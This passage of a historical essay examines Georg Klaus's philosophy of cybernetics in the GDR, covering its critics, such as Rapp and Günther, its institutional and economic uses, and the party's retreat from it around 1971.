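| Correct forecasts | Information transmitted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
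| 0% | 1 bit |

Lenin wanted the mind's reflection of the world to be true. Information theory can describe the channel between the world and the mind, but it does not explain what makes a thought correct. For example, a barometer that is always wrong transmits as much information as a perfect one, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse the forecast.

In later books Klaus found a better way to connect the two. According to Franz, he reworked Lenin's mental images as constructions made of signs and adopted an idea from the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch. In Steinbuch's definition, a system with an internal model of the outside world first tests possible actions in the model, then carries out only an action predicted to have the desired result. A chess player similarly works through the opponent's replies before moving a piece. The system learns by improving the model after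 successes and failures.

A wrong model now has consequences, so the Marxist test of practice applies again. Practical success is still weaker evidence of a model's truth than Klaus needed, since sailors navigated well for centuries while believing the sun circled the earth. Franz thinks the internal model would have let Klaus give up the notion of mental images altogether, though Klaus left that open.

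### Schematic and creative work

Klaus also applied the concept of the internal model to machines. The designer of a simple automaton fixes its model, and Klaus compared this to the doctrine that the mind brings ready-made categories to experience. A more advanced automaton revises its model based on what happens. This account does not limit thinking to living things.

In a 1960 article in *Neues Deutschland*, however, Klaus had denied that robots could think dialectically. This is the only task that Segal records him as denying to robots, and Segal does not give his reasons. The denial was clearly useful, whatever his argument for it, because it left philosophers with work that no computer could take over.

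The claim is hard to reconcile with Klaus's 1961 hypothesis that mathematics can model every dialectical contradiction. A computer can calculate the course of an arms race once someone has written the equations. People would still have to notice the contradiction and choose the equations, and perhaps dialectical thinking consists in doing that. But it would take a further argument to show that no machine could ever do this.

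Klaus examined the division of labour between people and machines in a two-part article, *Schematische und schöpferische geistige Arbeit in kybernetischer Sicht* (1961) (Schematic and Creative Mental Work from a Cybernetic Point of View). Franz, writing about Klaus's work in general, explains the contrast between schematic and creative thinking as one between algorithms and trial and error. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that leads to the result whenever one follows it. For example, to find the largest number that divides both 48 and 18, one divides 48 by 18, which leaves 12, and then 18 by 12, which leaves 6. Since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6. Creative work has no such series of steps, and in a later book Klaus wrote that the search for something new does not run in a straight line and also yields results nobody wanted or expected.

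Ashby's homeostat, a machine, already worked by trial and error, the method that Klaus associated with creativity, so his distinction between schematic and creative work does not assign the first to machines and the second to people. Franz reports that Klaus later looked forward to machines that would "play" with symbols at a speed and on a scale impossible for human nerves.

Klaus did see one limit in how computers handle signs. He took from the logician Joseph Bocheński a distinction between signs that have content and signs that have only rules for their use. A computer works with rules alone, so one has to give it instructions rather than a theory. Someone who multiplies long numbers on paper works in much the same way, getting the right answer without considering what multiplication is. The limit therefore affects how a machine reaches a result but does not rule out any particular result.

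The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár had proposed a more cautious approach at a conference in Leipzig in 1959. His definition of cybernetics, which Székely prefers to Klaus's, includes studying whether lower forms of motion can imitate higher ones in specified, limited functions, and what the limits of such imitation are. Kalmár thus left it to research to find what machines cannot do, whereas Klaus had announced one limit in advance.

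### Trial and error as a theory of the mind

In 1974 the philosopher Friedrich Rapp published a critique of the theory of knowledge in Klaus's later book *Kybernetik und Erkenntnistheorie* (Cybernetics and Theory of Knowledge, 1966), so his objections do not automatically apply to the 1961 book. Rapp noticed that Klaus relied more on materialism and the sciences than on Hegel's dialectics, and his criticisms did not depend on ideology.

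One of Rapp's objections concerned the connection Klaus drew between the structure of the brain and logical reasoning. There is good reason to doubt this connection, since a nerve circuit could carry out a fallacy as reliably as a valid inference, and its wiring would not show whether the reasoning was valid. Rapp also objected to treating information and its processing as basic concepts, because they do not account for the mind's ability to inquire into anything. A thermostat responds only to temperature, while a person can think about temperature, thermostats or the concept of information.

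Chess, which Klaus played, clearly illustrates Rapp's doubts about trial and error as an explanation of creative thinking. If each side always has 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, and a player who tried them blindly would run out of time. Good players consider only a few. Trial and error explains how they test a candidate move but not why that move occurred to them. Klaus could reply that an internal model, improved by experience, narrows the search. Most of the explanation would then depend on the model rather than the trials.

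Klaus also described human evolution as selection that depends on how people pick out and process signals from their environment, and he derived human goals solely from people's relation to that environment. Rapp questioned both ideas. The second poorly explains why Klaus himself had risked imprisonment for a persecuted party, unless the environment includes convictions and loyalties, in which case the theory excludes hardly anything.

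### Günther's charge of idealism

Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher working at the University of Illinois, made a different criticism of Eastern thinking about machines. Günther (1957) had argued in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (The Consciousness of Machines) that a theory of consciousness needs a logic with more than two values. In the preface to the second edition, dated July 1963, he noted how passionately dialectical materialists insisted that humans are superior to machines in principle, and he called this pure idealism. It seemed to him that cybernetics was making the West more materialist and the East more idealist.

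Günther's example was an article by the Bulgarian philosopher Todor Pavlov. The preface does not mention Klaus, and the bibliography lists him only for a 1962 review of another of Günther's books. The charge is still relevant to Klaus's claim about robots.

Whether Günther's objection is fair depends on why human thought is supposed to be superior. A materialist can consistently hold that thinking requires a living body or a life among other people, since these are material conditions that existing machines do not meet, but this reason would not apply to a machine that met them. Someone who says that no machine could ever think dialectically, however it was built, must suppose that thought depends on something that no artificial arrangement of matter could provide. A materialist would have a hard time saying what that is. Klaus's claim, as Segal reports it, includes no qualification that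 would answer Günther's objection.

Günther thought it meaningless to ask whether a human would still be superior to a fully conscious machine, and he did not believe that machines would prove superior either. In a 1952 essay, which he reprinted as an appendix, he compared the electronic brain with the first cart. The builder of the cart transferred part of the action of walking to wheels, and the designer of an electronic brain transfers part of the activity of thinking to a machine. The machine produces no consciousness of its own, but it may be able to turn the designer's actions back into the consciousness from which they came. Günther concluded that cyberneticians no longer had any reason to choose between idealism and materialism, a choice that was the basic question of philosophy for a Marxist like Klaus.

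## How was the book received in East and West?

Dietz published the fourth edition of Klaus's book in 1965, by which time it had grown to about 540 pages. Scholars also cite printings from 1962 and 1963. Segal mentions a Russian translation, which gave Soviet readers a book-length version of the argument that Kolman's Moscow lecture had begun.

In Hungary, Székely reviewed the first edition in *Kibernetika filozófiai szempontból* (1963). He called the book the only comprehensive attempt so far to solve the philosophical problems of cybernetics from a Marxist standpoint. He also meant this as a criticism of other philosophers, who he thought had fallen behind.

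He did object to Klaus's definition of cybernetics as the theory of how self-regulating systems are connected with their subsystems, because it doesn't specify which connections count. The heart, for instance, makes up a certain share of the body's weight, which is a connection between a self-regulating system and one of its parts but has nothing to do with cybernetics. Kalmár's definition avoids this problem by naming the organisation of systems and the processing of information within them. The objection is fair, but his definition brings back the disputed concept of information.

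Hungarian readers already knew Klaus as a critic of the Jesuits from his book on them, which the publisher Kossuth had brought out in 1960. In 1966 Kossuth published a translation of his second large work on cybernetics, *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* (Cybernetics and Society, 1964).

### Critics at home

The East German disputes over cybernetics left so few traces in print that Segal put a question mark after "controversies" in his chapter heading on them. Once it was clear that cybernetics had official support, few scientists cared to question it publicly. One of them was J. Segal, a namesake, who published critical remarks on its use in biology in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* in 1962.

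Segal describes the philosopher Hermann Ley as an irreconcilable opponent of Klaus who also resisted cybernetics. Ley's *Dämon Technik?* (Technology, a Demon?) came out in the same year as Klaus's book. But Ley also supervised a dissertation on determinism and cybernetics in molecular biology, and in 1970 he published an article on information processing, so he is unlikely to have rejected the whole science. He more likely objected to Klaus's version of it, or simply to Klaus. Segal notes that personal feuds became increasingly prominent.

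The fifth issue of the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* for 1962 presented several positions, in Klaus's "Für und wider die Kybernetik" (For and Against Cybernetics), an article by V. Stoljarow and K. H. Kannegiesser on philosophical questions of cybernetics, and Metzler's essay on information. Klaus devoted his twenty pages to the Soviet party congress of October 1961, which had promised to use cybernetics widely in production, planning and administration. This was shrewd, because anyone who still opposed cybernetics now had to oppose the congress as well, although a party programme could not answer philosophical objections.

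Stoljarow and Kannegiesser seem to have been concerned at least partly with how to define cybernetics, since Csizmas, in *Cybernetics — Marxism — Jurisprudence*, cites them between Klaus's definition and one from a 1964 philosophical dictionary. In 1968 the party journal *Neuer Weg* still treated the question as open and, for practical purposes, adopted the Soviet author Kitov's definition of cybernetics as the science of the best possible methods of control. Kitov's definition suited a party that intended to lead because it leaves room for someone who does the controlling, whereas Klaus's is about systems that regulate themselves.

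Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, whose dissertation Ley supervised, wrote the sharpest known criticism of the book, a review for the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* that was never published. He intended it as a contribution to overcoming dogmatism in philosophy. He attacked the orthodox social scientists who had held cybernetics back, and accused Georg Klaus of introducing it with a dogmatism of his own. Segal does not say what that dogmatism was, but Klaus's habit of treating "bourgeois" cyberneticians as unwitting dialectical materialists would fit the description.

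Segal attributes the rejection of Fuchs-Kittowski's review to Klaus's prestige as a survivor of the camps who had twice won the National Prize. But Segal's evidence comes from Fuchs-Kittowski's personal papers, so the editors' reasons remain unknown. The journal published another review, headed *G. Klaus* (1963). Fuchs-Kittowski did not oppose cybernetics, and later took charge of installing a computer at the Humboldt University. Because his review remained unpublished, Klaus never had to answer it in public.

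### From the academy to the economy

Klaus had begun to build an institutional base before the book came out. In February 1961 Günther Rienäcker, the general secretary of the Academy of Sciences, put him in charge of a commission for cybernetics, with Thiel, and later Liebscher, as its secretary. In 1962 the academy set up a full section for the subject, based on a memorandum Klaus had edited. Klaus asked Kurt Schröder to head the section because he knew scientists would accept it more easily under a well-known mathematician.

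The section mostly organised conferences. More than 600 people came to one on mathematics and physics in March 1962, and Czech and Hungarian delegates attended a general conference that October. Liebscher later remarked that nobody there suspected it would be the last of its kind. The physicists remained unconvinced. In December Rienäcker wrote to the Politburo, apparently just to inform it of the new section. According to Segal, a few lines of questions from "the physicists" were enough to set the party apparatus against the cyberneticians.

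A month later, in January 1963, Ulbricht told the SED's sixth congress that cybernetics deserved special promotion. Klaus devoted an article to the statement. The party was then preparing the New Economic System, a reform that Günter Mittag and Erich Apel had drawn up in response to the crisis that led to the Berlin Wall. It replaced the existing seven-year plan with a more flexible one running to 1970, and based industrial prices on production costs and planned profit rates. According to Thiel, Klaus wanted to make the economy more flexible "with Marx".

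In 1964 Ulbricht described the aim as "a certain self-regulation" of the economy on the basis of the plan. An economy could partly regulate itself and still follow a plan, just as a thermostat keeps to a setting that someone else has chosen. But the formula did not cover what should happen to the plan if firms kept missing it.

Klaus tried to show what cybernetics could do for a manager. In 1965, when he had been seriously ill for three years, he and Gerda Schnauß published an article in *Einheit* against bureaucracy, which in their view suffered from a lack of adaptability. They took a theorem of Shannon's about sampling. If a signal contains no oscillation faster than *B* cycles per unit of time, one can reconstruct it completely from separate measurements, provided that the interval between them satisfies

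Δ*t* < 1/(2*B*)

Klaus and Schnauß argued that the head of an association of state-owned firms should work out the bandwidth *B* of whatever he supervises, which would tell him how often to check and give orders. If a factory's stocks rise and fall once every four weeks, *B* is a quarter of a cycle per week, and the manager has to look more often than every two weeks. If he looks only every four weeks, he finds the same level each time and concludes that the stocks aren't changing. Looking every day creates what Klaus and Schnauß called superfluous administrative work.

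The advice is sound for regular fluctuations, but a supplier's sudden failure has no highest frequency, so the theorem gives no safe interval for detecting it. The theorem also assumes that the measurements are true, but a factory director who had missed his target had a strong incentive to inflate his figures.

Others saw the gap between theory and use. Mittag warned in 1966 that it was not enough to translate economic categories into the language of cybernetics. Segal found that plant managers were never able to apply the theory. Wüstneck told him that hundreds of young cyberneticians came home from training in the Soviet Union with no prospect of using what they had learned. Wüstneck, who headed an official commission on teaching cybernetics, said that nobody ever put its proposals into practice.

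None of this hurt sales. Segal reports nine editions of 100,000 copies each for *Was ist, was soll Kybernetik?* (What Is Cybernetics and What Is It For?), which Klaus and Liebscher published in 1966. If the figure is right, that makes 900,000 copies for a state of about 17 million people. The SED (1967) predicted at its seventh congress that cybernetics would become considerably more important for planning and managing social processes. In the second volume of the minutes, the SED (1967) also listed Klaus's dictionary of cybernetics among works that scholars had completed in honour of the congress.

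### The party as a learning system

As the party took cybernetics more seriously as a theory of society, it became harder to leave the party itself out of the theory. According to Segal, Klaus regarded the party as a learning system and gave a cybernetic interpretation of democratic centralism, the rule by which party members elect the leading bodies and then carry out their decisions. Segal does not tie these ideas to a particular book, but they belong to the same line of thought as *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft*.

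If shoes pile up unsold in the shops, a leadership that relies on commands tells the shops to try harder to sell them. A leadership that regulates treats the pile as a deviation and cuts production. Either may go on believing that it chose the right target. A leadership that learns has to ask why it expected people to want those shoes and change how it makes such estimates, and it may have to change the target too.

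This was awkward for the SED to admit. The party justified its leading role by claiming to know the laws of social development, whereas a learning system has only the knowledge it has acquired so far. Such a system depends on reports of failure from people who are not afraid to send them, and somebody outside the Politburo might notice a mistake first. Klaus did not need to attack the party's leading role openly, since anyone who followed the model through would end up asking who corrects the leadership.

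Metzler drew the GDR's administration as a pyramid, with a dense network of arrows showing information flowing to every level. The drawing keeps the hierarchy but makes it look less like a chain of command.

Party leaders noticed the danger early. In 1966, at the Politburo's request, Liebscher wrote a study on reorganising the party's internal information system. Mittag, Erich Honecker and Kurt Hager, the SED's chief ideologist, formally reprimanded him. According to Segal, they objected only to his cybernetic interpretation of information. Their objection is understandable, because by Shannon's measure a predictable slogan carries no information, however correct it is politically.

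The physicist Heinz Barwich, who had directed the GDR's Central Institute for Nuclear Research, put the problem more bluntly. In a 1965 interview with the Hamburg weekly *Die Zeit*, which Csizmas quotes, he said that communist states needed cybernetics to keep pace with the West, but that the machines had to be fed with information, a word that gave Russians the creeps. Barwich believed that communist rulers were forging the weapon that would destroy them, much as Marx's capitalists had created the proletariat. No computer brought the GDR down, but he was right that the rulers would find the free movement of information hard to tolerate.

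At its extraordinary congress in 1989, the SED-PDS (1989), as the party then called itself, criticised its earlier view of its own role, which had justified its claim to a monopoly of knowledge. It also regretted the attempts to silence critics such as Robert Havemann, who had attended Klaus's consultation on cybernetics in 1961 and later became a prominent dissident.

### The turn of 1969 to 1971

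Klaus's 1968 book on game theory drew new attacks. Dogmatic philosophers criticized him for citing "enemies of the proletarian class", including John von Neumann and the chess champion Emanuel Lasker. Segal connects these attacks with the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement of 1968, after which parties in many countries accused intellectuals of revisionism.

In late April 1969 the SED's Central Committee sharply criticised an article by Liebscher in the magazine *Spektrum*, and the magazine's chief editor lost his post at once. On 30 April Hager attacked Liebscher by name in *Neues Deutschland*. Segal thinks the Central Committee panicked over the possible challenge to the party's leading role. The timing supports him. On 5 April *Neues Deutschland* had run a feature on the Soviet cybernetician Viktor Glushkov, headlined "The Man Who Comes from the Future", so cybernetics was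 evidently still acceptable in the paper as long as it dealt with Soviet computers.

Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971. Segal quotes him as announcing at that year's party congress that cybernetics and systems research had finally proved to be pseudosciences. The remark would echo the Soviet dictionary of 1954, but it is unconfirmed. Segal's note cites only an article by Hager, not a speech by Honecker. The translator's introduction to *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR* (Segal and Gallus, 2021), an English version of the study, repeats the remark without a source. Honecker did tell the congress that the new five-year plan would give priority to consumer goods (*Erich Honecker on the “Unity of Economic and Social Policy”*, Honecker, 1971).

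Hager's article in *Einheit* that November was milder. He wrote that cybernetics and systems theory "are and remain" important, but that the party could not let them replace dialectical materialism or socialist political economy, or let the language of a special science become its political language. If it did, he argued, it would cease to be a Marxist-Leninist party. Hager would hardly have called cybernetics important in the party's own journal if the party's new leader had just declared it a pseudoscience.

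Klaus had agreed in print since 1960 that cybernetics could not replace Marxist philosophy. He and Hager disagreed about what this meant for the party, which Hager wanted to keep outside the theory. Klaus made some concessions, and Segal says his preface to the third edition of *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* can be read as self-criticism. He kept publishing on cybernetics, though his 1973 book *Kybernetik – eine neue Universalphilosophie der Gesellschaft?* (Cybernetics, a New Universal Philosophy of Society?) appeared in a series devoted to criticising bourgeois ideology.

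Cybernetics survived longest in economics, where its last East German conference took place in 1985. It was supposed to be the scientific foundation of the New Economic System, but Segal rejects the idea that it was to blame for the system's end. He has a good case, since managers rarely succeeded in applying it.

### Western readers and later historians

Western scholars were slow to notice the East German debate. In 1966 the American Michael Arbib surveyed cybernetics in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union without mentioning the GDR. The same year, R. C. Kwant reviewed Klaus's book in the Dutch-language *Tijdschrift voor Filosofie*. Segal describes Kirschenmann, who wrote on cybernetics and reflection in 1969, as a West German Marxist. But the subtitle of the English version, *Information and reflection* (Kirschenmann 1970), is about how dialectical materialism "copes with" the problems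 of cybernetics, which sounds more like the wording of an outside observer.

Csizmas was interested in what cybernetics meant for law and for communist rule, and had earlier written in an American army journal about its military uses. His references show how confident East German writers had become by the late 1960s. For example, the youth newspaper *Junge Welt* told readers in October 1967 that Marxists had been ahead of the cyberneticians.

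The first large Western study was *Dialektik und Kybernetik in der DDR* (Haufe, 1980), a University of Bochum dissertation that won a university prize in 1976. According to its subtitle, it relates theoretical debate to political and social development, but Segal found the approach purely philosophical and noted that much of the text consisted of quotations, in equal measure from Klaus and Marx.

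Segal's study is mainly about politics and institutions. In his view, Klaus made cybernetics acceptable by giving it a Marxist reading, and made Marxism look modern by giving it a cybernetic one. The historian Mitchell Ash told him that psychology benefited too, because cybernetics helped a scientific psychology appear compatible with Marxist thought. Baker puts more weight on adaptation, saying that Klaus modified an American theory for East German use and that economic planners then took up the result. The two accounts are compatible, but Baker's makes it easier to see why the theory could fail politically after succeeding philosophically, since planners and party leaders wanted different things from it than Klaus did.

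Most of what is known about the quarrels comes from five former participants, among them Thiel, Liebscher, Wüstneck and Fuchs-Kittowski, whom Segal interviewed in 1996 and 1997. Segal acknowledges that all the former cyberneticians presented themselves to some degree as victims, and that after 1990 people had good reason to remember having always been critical of the party. Their recollections sometimes contradicted what the archives had led him to expect. The printed record is also one-sided, because opponents of cybernetics left few traces under Ulbricht. Segal's account of the attack on Liebscher relies on Liebscher's own book, although the book reprints the documents.

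People continued to argue about missed chances after the GDR ended. In 1993 *Neues Deutschland* printed an article by Thiel, and its editors argued fiercely over whether cybernetics could have saved the GDR. Alexander Gallus, Segal's English translator, also believes that the Soviet Union would have eased its economic troubles if it had really committed to cybernetics. Nobody can test such claims, and anyone who makes them has to explain how better models would have helped when planners received false figures and leaders did not want to hear true ones. Scholars in Berlin have remembered Klaus less politically. *Kybernetik, Logik, Semiotik* (Banse, 2015) contains 599 pages of papers from a conference for the hundredth anniversary of his birth, with cybernetics as one of his subjects alongside logic and the theory of signs.
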